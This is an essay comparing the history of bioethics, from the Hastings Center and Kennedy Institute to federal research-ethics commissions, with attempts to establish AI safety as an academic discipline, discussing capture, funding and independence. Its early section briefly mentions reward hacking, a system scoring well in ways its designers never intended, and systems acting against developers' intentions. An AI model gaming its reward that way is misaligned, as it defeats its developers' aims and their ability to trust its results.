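# What the history of bioethics suggests about making AI safety an academic discipline

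## Why bioethics is compared with AI safety, and where the two differ

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, and the occupation of advising on them. A bioethicist might help a hospital decide whether to take a dying patient off a ventilator, or advise a government on what researchers must explain to volunteers in a drug trial. The field draws on philosophy, law, theology, medicine and social science. The Hastings Center's *What Is Bioethics?*, an introduction from the field's oldest research centre, includes artificial intelligence among the subjects of bioethics. Hardly anyone worked in bioethics for a living in 1960, but almost every American hospital now has an ethics committee.

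AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that act against their developers' intentions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the early case for it, arguing that a machine with general intelligence could threaten humanity's survival. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts how the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into a technical agenda of five problems. One of them is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers never wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, has heavily influenced the field.

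AI ethics, a neighbouring field, focuses on the social harms of systems already in use, such as biased hiring software. It grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and its relations with AI safety range from open confrontation to deliberate efforts to connect the two fields. Most scholars who have compared AI with medicine had AI ethics in mind, so their arguments apply only partly to AI safety.

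### What to compare

Bioethics and AI safety both began with a few worried scholars, many of them outside the profession they were worried about, and both later acquired money, posts and official duties. This process is institutionalization, in which a concern gains lasting organisations, paid jobs, training, rules and legal standing. Four aspects of it should be considered separately, because a field can gain on one and lose on another. Academic standing depends on journals, degrees and professorships, and on whether other scholars take the work seriously. Institutional roles are the jobs and committees that an organisation has to deal with before it acts. Influence on rules means influence on laws, professional codes and the conditions that funders attach to grants. Independence, the hardest to measure, is the freedom to reach and publish unwelcome conclusions about the people who provide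 funding or access.

Sociologists use the word jurisdiction for an occupation's recognised right to be the one that answers a certain kind of question. Troubled people once went to the clergy, for example, but psychotherapists have since won much of that work. In *The system of professions*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott bases a theory of professions on such contests. He argues that an occupation counts as a profession only if it can use abstract knowledge to claim new jurisdictions.

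Capture happens when a reviewer or a whole field comes to serve the interests of those it reviews, through money, jobs, access or shared outlook. The European Commission's expert group on AI is a suspected case. Its draft guidelines had a section on "red lines", things that developers should never build, but the final 2019 version left it out. Casiraghi (2023), in *Anything new under the sun?*, reports that many members were uncomfortable with the section. The philosopher Véliz (2019), in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, relays the blunter explanation that the group had too many industry representatives and too few professional ethicists.

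Credentialing means using degrees, examinations, certificates or publication records to decide who counts as qualified. As Mittelstadt points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), almost no country requires a licence to write software. A programmer expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery can therefore keep working, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can no longer practise medicine.

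An embedded reviewer is a person or board that judges an organisation's work from inside it, with some claim to independence. A hospital ethics committee is a familiar example. A doctor may go against its advice, but is likely to face worse consequences if the case then goes badly. Véliz wants every technology company to have an ethics committee whose members keep their jobs whatever they recommend, which would help protect their independence.

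### Where the comparison comes from

Véliz compares Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", with the Hippocratic instruction to do no harm, and finds both equally useless to a practitioner facing a hard case. Matthew Gaudet, in AI and Faith's *What Can Bioethics Teach AI Ethics?*, lists four parallels between medicine in the 1960s and AI now: very fast technical growth, scholars arriving from many disciplines, little conversation between those disciplines, and an industry with no habit of ethical reflection. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites medical review boards as a precedent for a formal veto over military uses of AI research.

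The comparison has a more practical origin in AI safety. In 2016 and 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving and one of the main funders of AI safety, wanted to know how young fields grow and whether donors can speed them up. To find out, Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied eight histories, including those of environmentalism, geriatric medicine and the conservative legal movement. He chose them partly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. Of the eight, he covered bioethics most thoroughly.

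The main lesson of bioethics concerns who decides a profession's moral questions. For decades, American doctors had answered the moral questions of medicine themselves. From the 1960s, new procedures such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Scandals raised more of them, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for forty years. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers took up these questions full-time. When government commissions and courts looked for experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these outsiders already had a literature and a vocabulary.

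Muehlhauser drew on Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, who had asked in *Before Bioethics* (2013) why bioethics arose in America, when transplants and dialysis machines upset medical morality just as much in Europe. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each physician to interpret its principles privately, and Baker thinks this left a vacuum of moral authority. European medical societies kept their authority. The Dutch society, for example, negotiated the terms of euthanasia with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no major part in the decision. This is the best evidence in the study that the American profession's neglect of ethics was the cause, because Europe had the same technology but its medical profession acted differently. Health systems and courts also differed, however, and Baker's comparison cannot rule these out as causes.

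Two of the other cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, are fields that stalled. Cryonics uses very low temperatures to preserve people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope that later doctors will revive them. In half a century, cryonics companies had preserved about 250 people. From the 1980s, Eric Drexler championed molecular nanotechnology, the idea of tiny machines that build objects atom by atom. The US government largely left him out when it wrote its National Nanotechnology Initiative into law in 2003.

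Muehlhauser found the same sequence in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, the cryobiologists and the chemists. Those scientists then excluded them. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists amended their societies' bylaws to block cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged a California funeral regulator to close the cryonicists down. Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this mattered, since both ideas may have stalled simply because the science was doubtful. Still, the parallel would have been uncomfortable for AI safety in 2016, when its best-known arguments concerned machines that nobody had built and came from people outside computer science.

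A funder produced the study, and grant-makers have an interest in finding that grants work. Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, "often work". But he also wrote that his summary of bioethics "might be substantially wrong", left open whether the rise of bioethics had done good, and said that its early donors, with perhaps $10–20 million between them, "got lucky" in the size of the effect. Readers may have remembered the conclusion better than the caveats. The EA Forum's *Field building* entry lists the study as further reading, and Coefficient Giving now has a team that funds training programmes, university groups and workshops, mostly on AI. One of its members argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that such spending has been extremely effective.

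### What medicine had and AI development lacks

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and their lists looked much like the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice. Principlism is bioethicists' term for settling cases by weighing such principles. Mittelstadt, who works on data ethics at Oxford, thought the resemblance was misleading. He argued that principles influenced medicine because medicine already had four supports that AI development lacks.

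The first difference is that doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that builds software for insurers or criminal courts has no equivalent of a patient, and its managers owe their duty to shareholders. Medicine also has professional norms that doctors have revised over centuries, often after disasters. AI developers come from many backgrounds and may never see the people their work harms.

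Medicine also has tested methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have review committees, accreditation and detailed codes, whereas the comparable methods for designing values into software had been used mainly in universities. Finally, medicine has legal accountability, since patients can sue and medical boards can end a career. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on conduct merely by existing, but does have one when an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it.

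Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also worry about money and that private companies develop many new drugs, but he argues that strict regulation stops medical institutions from putting their budgets ahead of patients. When he wrote, AI companies faced only partial rules, such as data protection law.

A better reply than the one about money is that medicine acquired some of these supports late. Under the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, patients owed physicians "prompt and implicit" obedience; the modern code, which Véliz quotes beside it, says that patients may refuse any treatment. Almost no hospitals had ethics committees before the 1970s. And if Baker is right that organised medicine had stopped making authoritative moral statements by 1903, the professional norms on which Mittelstadt's contrast depends were weak when bioethics arrived. Casiraghi, a critic of principlism,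 accepts that AI principles might just need time.

Medicine already had licences, malpractice suits and medical boards when bioethics emerged, but people worried about AI had nothing similar. Law can change that, and the European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and said that a regulatory framework with clear duties to users would count as a success for the principled approach. His point about shared aims also applies somewhat less to AI safety. Nobody wants a catastrophe, so developers and bystanders agree on the goal more than an insurer and a rejected applicant do. They can still disagree sharply over how likely a catastrophe is and how much delay to accept to avoid it.

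### Ethics in the service of research

Casiraghi doubts that the record of bioethics is worth copying. He traces four programmes that followed or overlapped one another in the United States and Europe, each later one partly a response to complaints about an earlier one. Bioethics came first. Technology assessment advised legislators on the likely effects of new technology; the US Congress opened an office for it in 1972 and closed it in 1995, after critics had called the office too close to the Democrats. Research on ethical, legal and social implications developed around the Human Genome Project in the 1990s. Responsible research and innovation, which the European Commission favoured from the 2010s, involved industry and the public early and treated ethics as an aid to technology.

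He argues that these programmes often made research acceptable to the public without challenging its goals. The European Commission set up a group of six advisers on the ethics of biotechnology in 1991, while its plans for industrial farming were meeting public resistance. A Green member of the European Parliament reported that many public-interest groups saw the committee as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion". Principlism contributed to this because it suits questions about how to do something properly, and scholars who wanted to ask whether to do it at all were left out of the discussion. Casiraghi sees the same pattern in the Commission's work on AI. Besides dropping the red lines, the expert group invited comment only on its closing checklist, not on the principles behind it.

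The argument rests on official documents and on sociologists' accounts of motive. It does not compare research that had ethics advisers with research that had none, so it cannot establish how much the advisers helped research go ahead. It also covers only government bodies, not university departments. The history began differently in America, where the federal government wanted more control over scientists after a series of scandals.

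AI safety still seems open to this charge. The 2016 agenda is narrower than the worry Bostrom and Yudkowsky had started from. It consists of five problems in building AI systems well, and a researcher can work on all of them without asking whether a company should build the system.

### Insiders, and a handful of companies

The early bioethicists mostly judged work that other people did. A theologian who wrote about heart transplants did not perform them and had no surgical career to protect. Many AI safety researchers, however, build the systems whose dangers they study. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now runs Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Insiders know far more about the technology they judge than the theologian did, but they depend on their company for their salaries, shares and access to models. They therefore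 risk capture from their first day at work, whereas in bioethics capture could set in only as outsiders took money and posts.

This changes how Muehlhauser's lesson applies to AI safety. American bioethicists gained authority over medical ethics because doctors had neglected it. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, hire safety staff, publish safety research and write their own policies. By Baker's reasoning, they are more like the European medical societies, which kept control of medical ethics and left outside ethicists a secondary role.

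Another difference is that medicine has thousands of hospitals and medical schools, while frontier AI has a handful of companies. An ethicist who falls out with one hospital can look for work at another, and regulators can compare places where a rule applies with places where it does not. An evaluator who falls out with one frontier developer may lose access to a large share of the systems there are to evaluate. But if five companies adopt a good rule, it covers most of the field at once, faster than any rule has spread through medicine.

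### What one successful field can show

Bioethics had donors, scandals, startling new machines, a distracted medical profession, sympathetic judges and a public losing its trust in doctors, all within about fifteen years. We can't tell from the history alone which of these possible causes made the field grow, because there is only one outcome to study. Muehlhauser's impression was that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he added that this is hard to know.

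Choosing famous cases makes the problem worse. Fields that had workshops and fellowships and then faded leave few histories behind, so a survey that depends on good histories will include too many successes. It can show that a method is compatible with success, but not how often the method succeeds. The causes of growth also vary among the eight cases. Environmentalism grew mostly from small donors and local events, while a single foundation did much to build American geriatrics.

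Comparing bioethics with AI shows that scandal alone is not enough to produce a national commission. The exposure of the Tuskegee study led to one on research ethics. Gaudet notes that AI has had its own scandals, such as Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data and the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, whose software he counts as a case of machine autonomy, but that none of them led to a comparable commission. Forming one is harder still for AI safety, because the harm its researchers fear most has not happened, and a commission needs something to investigate.

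Muehlhauser admired Steven Teles's history of the conservative legal movement more than almost any other book he read for the project. Teles, a political scientist, warned imitators against making "carbon copies" of the movement's organisations. He thought those organisations had worked because their founders designed them around particular weaknesses of the movement and particular strengths of its opponents.

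## How bioethics became an academic subject, 1960s to 1980s

### New machines

Doctors were among the first to ask outsiders for help with medicine's new moral problems. By the 1950s mechanical ventilators could keep deeply unconscious patients breathing even when they had little prospect of recovery. In 1957 anaesthetists at an international congress asked Pope Pius XII when they should try to resuscitate a patient and when they could stop. At an American congress on medical ethics in 1966, a speaker told his colleagues that such problems were theological, social and legal, and that doctors and clergy should work on them together (quoted in Stevens, *The History of Bioethics*, 2014).

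Biologists were worried too. Geneticists at a 1963 conference at Ohio Wesleyan University compared their position with that of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb and later regretted its consequences. Guido Pontecorvo said that scientists now knew they had a duty to tell society what their discoveries implied. The biologist Salvador Luria thought a scientist might have to give up a line of research that was clearly leading to evil uses.

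The most famous dilemma of the decade was who should receive dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Until 1960 doctors could use it only for short periods, because each session damaged the patient's blood vessels. Belding Scribner, a Seattle physician, then devised a shunt, a tube that stayed in the patient's arm and allowed treatment to continue for years. There were far too few machines, so a Seattle committee made up mostly of people who were not doctors chose which patients to treat. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist and historian of the field, wrote that bioethics arose because of this shunt. *Albert R. Jonsen, The New Medicine and the Old Ethics*, a review of the book where he wrote this, treats the claim as an example of history that includes a few striking facts and leaves out the rest.

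Heart transplants began in 1967. Surgeons needed healthy hearts from people who had died, and a ventilator could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Doctors therefore had to decide whether a patient in this state was already dead.

### The research scandals

In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that described 22 unethical experiments on people. One took place at Willowbrook, a state institution in New York, where researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. Beecher left out the researchers' names, and he still thought that a patient's best protection was an informed and conscientious investigator.

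The Tuskegee study became public in 1972. The US Public Health Service had enrolled 600 poor Black men in Alabama and withheld penicillin from those with syphilis after the drug became a standard cure in the 1940s.

Many accounts of bioethics begin with cases like these. The ethicist Jonathan Moreno, interviewed in The MIT Press Reader's *Bioethics Was Forged in Horror. It Can Be Lost the Same Way*, says that the field emerged when everyone was worried about human experimentation. But Tuskegee, the best-known case, became public too late to have started the field. Stevens points out in a note that the public learned of it only after bioethics had begun to acquire institutions. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Short histories tend to make this order unclear. Muehlhauser gives Tuskegee as an example of the scandals that seemed to demand ethical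 analysis from the 1960s, and Lawrence, in *Bioethics transformed*, mentions it before the first centres.

Beecher's article and Willowbrook came early enough to have influenced bioethics, but Stevens doubts that historians have shown that it depended on them. The field may simply have come after them. Nuremberg gives her doubt some support. In 1947 American judges there convicted Nazi doctors of crimes against humanity and set out a code for research on human subjects, but no field of bioethics followed. Most American doctors thought the Nazis' crimes had little to do with their own practice, and the law professor Jay Katz thought they forgot the code almost at once.

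In an essay for the Hastings Center's fiftieth anniversary, its co-founder, the philosopher Daniel Callahan, recalled browsing medical journals in a New York library and noticing articles about new ethical problems. He wrote that dialysis and ventilators had drawn him and his co-founder to the subject, and that the Center's first major project was on brain death. His account does not put scandal first either, but a founder's memory after fifty years is not conclusive. The essay also lists research on human subjects among the Center's early topics, and the Center later named its lifetime achievement award after Beecher.

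### Why outsiders got the job

Scandals and new medical technology can explain why people asked moral questions about medicine, but not why they stopped accepting doctors' answers. Robert Baker attributes this to a vacuum of moral authority left by the American Medical Association. He adds that the association spent much of its energy in these years opposing both public health insurance for the old and the poor and the racial integration of medicine.

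Besides the Dutch case, Baker's other European case is Britain. It had the same dialysis machines and the same shortage, but the National Health Service quietly limited treatment to younger patients. There was no public committee and, in Baker's account, no protest from bioethicists. The British case counts against Jonsen's claim about the shunt.

Britain also had medical scandals, and in 1969 an official inquiry reported on the abuse of elderly and psychiatric patients at Ely Hospital in Cardiff. According to Lawrence, though, the first British bioethics centre did not open until 1977, and Manchester's influential one followed in 1986. The comparison is imperfect, because Ely concerned the care of patients rather than experiments on them, but it suggests that a scandal will not create a new group of experts where the medical profession can still settle the matter itself.

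A serious objection to Baker is that leading doctors bitterly opposed a national commission on medicine and ethics when senators proposed one in 1968. The historian David Rothman, whom Stevens quotes, describes surgeons, geneticists and psychiatrists fighting to keep their authority over medical matters. A profession that had abandoned ethics would hardly have done that. Baker's argument still holds if it is about what the profession had produced, not what it wanted. Doctors still claimed the right to decide, but for sixty years their association had issued no authoritative moral positions that they could offer to a senator or a judge.

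The most likely explanation combines these causes. New technology gave the founders of bioethics their subject, and the weakness of the medical profession's own ethics led people to listen to them. The Tuskegee study became a factor only later, through the national commission that followed its exposure. Beecher's influence is harder to judge because he was a doctor writing for other doctors.

Theologians supplied much of the early energy in bioethics. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Transformation of Bioethics* traces this energy to people caught up in their churches' increasingly futile arguments about contraception, sterilisation and abortion. Sociologists were also studying hospitals. By the 1980s, however, philosophers dominated the field. At Hastings, Callahan found it very hard to get them to sit down with the theologians, whose views they scorned.

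Rothman thinks that one case at Johns Hopkins Hospital helped the philosophers by helping to make individual ethics, rather than the study of power, the language of the new field. The parents of a baby with Down syndrome refused permission for a routine operation to clear a blocked intestine, and the baby starved to death over fifteen days. Hospital staff told people outside the hospital, and a film about the case caused public outrage. People argued about what a doctor owed to this child and who had the right to decide, which are questions for moral philosophy. A sociologist might have asked why most babies in intensive care came from poor families, or whether the money spent on their care would do more good elsewhere.

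### Hastings and Georgetown

Callahan had disliked doing his philosophy doctorate at Harvard. His teachers analysed concepts, and when he complained that nobody discussed what makes a good life, one of them told him that philosophers no longer did that. He became an editor at the Catholic magazine *Commonweal*, then travelled the world on a Ford Foundation grant to write a book about abortion. He said he started a centre to give philosophy "some social bite, some relevance," according to The New Republic's *The Right and Wrong Answers*.

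Daniel Callahan suggested the idea for what became the Hastings Center to his neighbour Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, at a Christmas party in 1968. Neither man had ever run an organisation or raised money. In *From the Foundation Up* (2017), Callahan wrote that they had to invent a field as well as an organisation. The Center began on the second floor of his house in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York, with a loan from his mother. By the end of its first year it had grants from the Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities, and two private donors, John D. Rockefeller III and Elizabeth Dollard.

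Foundations had no programmes for this sort of work. In *An Interview with Dr. Daniel Callahan, Bioethics Pioneer*, Callahan explains how he got round this. He would ask middle-aged officials whether they had trouble caring for elderly parents, or had adult children who could not conceive, and then say that the Center worked on these problems. He did not mention ethics. Several officials found him money from a side fund.

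Callahan and Gaylin had expected to employ four or five people at most. By 1971 the Center was receiving about ten inquiries a day, many from people who had read about it in the newspapers. Its budget doubled every year until 1974 and was $1 million by 1977. The Center hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and published the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal. Meetings were small and often took place in the founders' homes, where people from opposing camps ate and drank together before they argued. For controversial subjects, Callahan avoided inviting the leader of a faction and looked for someone less prominent who had not settled on a position.

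The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, by contrast, belonged to a university, Georgetown in Washington, and had a single large funder from the start. The Kennedy Foundation, a family charity, gave $1.35 million to establish it in 1971 under André Hellegers, a professor of obstetrics. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built a large research library, compiled a bibliography and an encyclopedia of bioethics, gave courses and made television programmes. Two of its early scholars, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which became the field's standard textbook. Beauchamp was also the main author of the government's Belmont Report on research ethics.

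The Kennedy Institute also did much to define "bioethics." Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher in Wisconsin, had wanted the word to cover human survival and the environment as well as health. The narrower meaning used at Georgetown, ethics applied to medicine and biological research, became standard. Stevens thinks this kept the new field at a distance from the growing environmental movement, which was much more willing to challenge powerful institutions.

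Other funders paid for smaller projects. The Kennedy Foundation supported teaching at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and at the University of Wisconsin's medical school in 1973. The Russell Sage Foundation helped start the Society for Health and Human Values, which grew out of a committee of Methodists and Presbyterians.

Muehlhauser's estimate of $10–20 million covers all of this, from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The figure is rough but consistent with the sums on record, such as the Kennedy gift and the Hastings budget. At its 1977 level, Hastings alone would have spent $10 million in ten years. The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey, who watched the field closely as it grew, go further than he does. They think it highly likely that bioethics would have been stillborn without grants from private foundations and federal agencies.

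### A course for every medical student

In 1972 researchers asked 102 American medical schools how they taught ethics, and 94 replied. None required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen did not teach the subject at all. Another 56 touched on it in related courses such as legal medicine or psychiatry, and about a third of schools offered an elective.

By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics during the first two years of training. In 1998 the Association of American Medical Colleges made knowledge of ethical theories and principles a goal for every accredited school. In a 2008 survey, all 59 schools in the sample required coursework in bioethics.

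These figures are the strongest evidence for the vacuum Baker describes. The schools belonged to the medical profession, and nobody outside it was stopping them from teaching ethics in 1972. Because no school required a course, publishers had no market for a medical ethics textbook and did not produce one. When the schools began to require the subject, the available book was the one Beauchamp and Childress had written at Georgetown. Students and members of new hospital ethics committees learned to discuss cases using its four principles, and the American Medical Association's principles played little part.

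The surveys show that within twelve years the subject went from optional everywhere to compulsory almost everywhere, and that people trained outside medicine had written much of what students read. Compulsory teaching gave bioethics a steady demand for teachers, which foundation grants alone could not have guaranteed. The surveys count courses, but they do not show how long a course lasted, who taught it or whether it changed the way doctors treated patients.

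### "Bioethics as a Discipline"

In 1974 the Library of Congress added "bioethics" to its catalogue as a subject, citing Daniel Callahan's 1973 essay "Bioethics as a Discipline". Despite the title, Callahan wrote that bioethics was not yet a full discipline. Most of the people in it had come from other fields and were more or less inventing it as they went along. They had no agreed standards of good work and no settled way of teaching. He saw this as an opportunity, because he found established disciplines arrogant, isolated and narrow.

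Callahan told three self-deprecating stories in the essay, which a Brazilian journal republished as *A Bioética como Disciplina* in 2017. In one, he spends months persuading a group of doctors that medical training does not qualify them to make ethical decisions. They finally agree, then bring him a distressing case and demand a yes or no answer. Callahan mumbles that he is not really qualified to give one. The doctors ask who is, if neither they nor a philosopher who studies medical ethics all day can decide.

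Callahan gave the bioethicist three tasks. The first was to identify which problems raised moral questions, and the second was to provide a systematic way of thinking them through. The third, which he thought by far the hardest, was to help doctors and scientists reach the right decision in the time they had. A method was no use if it couldn't help them decide what to do about a patient by four o'clock the next day. He also warned against what he called disciplinary reductionism, in which a philosopher turns a messy case into a textbook dispute, such as whether utilitarianism is true, because philosophers know how to conduct that kind of dispute.

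Callahan wanted bioethicists to learn some science, some history, the usual methods of philosophy and theology, and how doctors and researchers live and what pressures they face. He admitted that the list was impossible. He also proposed judging the field's success by how much doctors and scientists called on bioethicists for help. He therefore thought the field should begin with the problems that doctors and scientists believed they had, even though they would nearly always be wrong about the real problem. He thought philosophers would be wrong about as often, and he hoped that constant argument over real cases would correct both sides.

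Bioethics acquired much of what a university discipline has. By 1980 it had journals, an encyclopedia and a textbook, and departments and centres followed. Jonsen became chairman of a department of medical history and ethics at the University of Washington, though *How Bioethics Made Strangers Bedfellows*, a review essay, notes that his degrees were in philosophy and religious studies. Harvard Medical School opened a bioethics centre in 1989, and Lawrence reports that almost all major universities now have groups working in the field. The first generation held doctorates in other subjects, but later students could take degrees in bioethics and plan careers as bioethicists, which nobody could have done in 1965.

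A shared method was harder to find. The four principles came closest, because they gave philosophers, nurses and lawyers a common way to describe a case. But they provide no rule for which should take priority when two conflict, and sociologists objected that the principles' emphasis on the individual was more American than universal. Some bioethicists still regard the field as a meeting place for other disciplines. Judged by its method, bioethics remains a subject that several disciplines study, but it passed Callahan's test because hospitals, courts and governments came to consult bioethicists.

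Callahan was unhappy with the result. Schütz's *Strategic Ambiguity* compares the 1973 essay with Callahan's later writings and interviews, in which he complained that the field had become more interested in means than in ends. He called the reliance on principles "the main reductionist agent" in bioethical thinking. He also thought that large questions about how biology was affecting society had given way to small ones about consent forms, partly because the large ones were harder to raise money for. The essay had appeared in *Hastings Center Studies*, a journal he had intended for longer, more reflective work, which the Center closed in 1974 after two volumes.

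Schütz argues that Callahan's own programme contributed to this, because a field that starts from doctors' problems and measures itself by doctors' demand for its services will tend to accept their view of what needs deciding. Schütz relies on one man's writings and acknowledges that this is an individual's view of the field. Still, the risk Schütz identifies did not depend on any funder, and the early decisions at Hastings show how it worked in practice.

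### What Hastings turned down

The founders wanted the Center to be independent, so they refused to attach it to a university. This was partly a matter of taste, since Callahan found universities stifling and magazine people livelier. A university department would also have pressed the staff to publish for colleagues in their own disciplines, and the Center existed to bring the disciplines together. At first the founders took money only from foundations, government and private donors, to avoid corporate influence.

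Because the Hastings Center stayed outside universities, it had to raise its budget every year and could not offend funders as safely as a tenured professor could. Thomas Murray, who took charge of Hastings in 1999, wrote in Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* that the head of this "fiercely independent" institute was accountable to many constituencies. The founders had kept companies and deans at a distance, but they depended heavily on grantmakers.

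Those people wanted problems solved. In 1971 an official at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare warned the Center that administrators would take little interest in it unless it offered resolutions as well as analysis. That year a clinical director at the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, told the Center's members that they were "negative" and should have spent more time on improving society and the individual.

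The Center had a federal grant to study the ethical, legal and policy questions that genetic technologies raised. When it applied for a renewal in 1975, the National Institutes of Health turned it down, partly because the agency thought the application showed an "antitechnological" bias and put individual rights ahead of the greatest good of the greatest number. The agency also complained that the Center had not issued guidelines to help organisations that ran genetic screening programmes.

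An agency can have good reasons to refuse a renewal, and these were only some of the reasons. But calling an ethics project antitechnological is an objection to the direction of its conclusions, and preferring the greatest good over individual rights is itself a contested moral position. The government funder penalised ethicists partly for the side they favoured in an ethical argument.

Hastings was also under pressure from the opposite side. Some critics wanted it to expose the abuses it learned of, campaign for laws and get "out of the ivory tower and into the streets." Several Black organisations went to court to challenge compulsory screening of schoolchildren for sickle-cell anaemia. This inherited blood disease mainly affects Black people in the United States. The Center published guidelines on conducting mass genetic screening but declined to join the lawsuit. It also discouraged requests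 to take part in other legal actions, and chose to advise doctors and scientists rather than address the general public.

There was a reasonable case for these choices. The Center's fellows came from medicine, science, law, philosophy and theology, and a lawsuit would have forced them to take sides on questions they disagreed about. Its leaders wanted the Center to be seen as non-ideological so that people on both sides of a dispute would talk to it. The groups that sued could find lawyers without the Center's help, but few other places could bring geneticists and theologians together for several days. And if states were going to screen children whatever ethicists thought, good guidelines might protect the children better than a protest would. The Catholic Health Association's *Book Review* of Stevens's earlier book on the field describes the Center's approach as conciliatory, and its guidelines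 as an attempt to steer medicine in directions that respected people's rights.

Stevens thinks the choices had greater drawbacks than this suggests. A guideline on how to screen assumes that screening will go ahead, and leaves out whether the programme should exist, who wanted it and what power its sponsors have over the people they test. In the 1960s, writers such as Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse asked such questions about science as a whole and found a large audience. Stevens argues that Hastings turned their political criticism into procedural management, and so helped the public accept technologies that had once seemed alarming.

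She gives two causes: the limits that came with funding and the Center's wish to avoid factions. The evidence for the second seems stronger. Funders pressed for guidelines from 1971 on, and the Center produced them. But in his 1973 essay Callahan was already defending the ethicist's reluctance to act as an advocate, and his habit of inviting people who promoted no particular position fits that reluctance. Losing the federal grant also did not cripple the Center, which had its $1 million budget two years later. It could probably have survived being somewhat more combative, at least while private foundations remained willing to pay.

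It is unclear whether a more combative Hastings Center would have achieved more. Its guidelines did not win over the National Institutes of Health, which complained that there were too few of them, but an institute that sued state governments might have lost the support of the doctors whose decisions it hoped to influence. Stevens does not point to a comparable centre that took a more combative approach and flourished. She is most persuasive on the narrower point that once the Center mostly gave advice on how to proceed, it had little occasion to recommend stopping, even when its members had doubts.

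Callahan came to a similar view in old age. In the interview, from about 2016, he said he was gathering a small group to find ways of stopping harmful research early. Commissions usually met after scientists had done the work, he said, and could then only regulate it. He compared this to the Hudson River, where people cleaned up waste for years before anyone thought to stop companies from discharging it.

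## Government bioethics commissions, 1974 to today

In the 1970s the federal government became the main customer for bioethical argument. It paid for reports and turned some of their conclusions into regulations. This gave bioethicists far more influence than journals and courses could have, but it also let politicians and officials choose most of the questions.

### A broad commission and a narrow one

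Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota proposed a National Commission on Health Science and Society in 1968, soon after the first heart transplants, to consider how medical science as a whole was affecting the country. Senate hearings ran from March 7 to April 2, according to the National Library of Medicine, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg spoke at them twice. Leading doctors opposed the idea, and it went no further. Mondale tried again in 1971. "We urgently need to take counsel from some of our best minds," he told the Senate, in a speech that appears in *Ethical Existential Developments in Contemporaneous American Medicine*.

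The exposure of the Tuskegee study in 1972 gave Congress a reason to act, though on a smaller problem. The government set up a panel on the study, and one of its subcommittees, chaired by the law professor Jay Katz, found that the protection of research subjects was "a current and widespread problem". Katz wanted a permanent National Human Investigation Board.

Congress passed the *National Research Act* in 1974. It authorised about $208 million to train scientists and created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, usually known as the National Commission. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed its eleven members, exactly five of whom had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers were in the minority. The Institute of Medicine's *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards* (1995) lists the members as five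 scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and a social worker. One of the ethicists was Albert Jonsen.

Congress gave the commission two years and later extended its term, and it worked for nearly four. It could hold hearings and demand information from any federal department, but it had no enforcement power. The Secretary was required only to publish each recommendation, invite comments, decide within 180 days whether to act on it, and publish his reasons if he refused.

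Katz later called the decision against a permanent board "a subterfuge". He suspected that senators wanted to avoid a public debate about when, if ever, researchers may use people for the benefit of society in experiments those people do not fully understand. The law is consistent with his suspicion. It provided for a permanent council on research subjects, to start in July 1976, but the council could only advise the Secretary, who would also chair it.

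George Annas, another law professor, thought that the commission had endorsed the status quo. According to Stevens, he believed its members never questioned the assumptions that research is good, that experiments almost never do harm, and that review boards dominated by researchers can protect the subjects. *The Belmont Report*, the commission's best-known work, does open by citing the substantial benefits of scientific research. The sociologist Bradford Gray, who had worked on the commission's staff, found more support for Annas's view when he surveyed former members and staff in 1993. They counted the commission's study of review boards as a success partly because it had reinforced the existing system (Gray 1995, in *Bioethics Commissions*).

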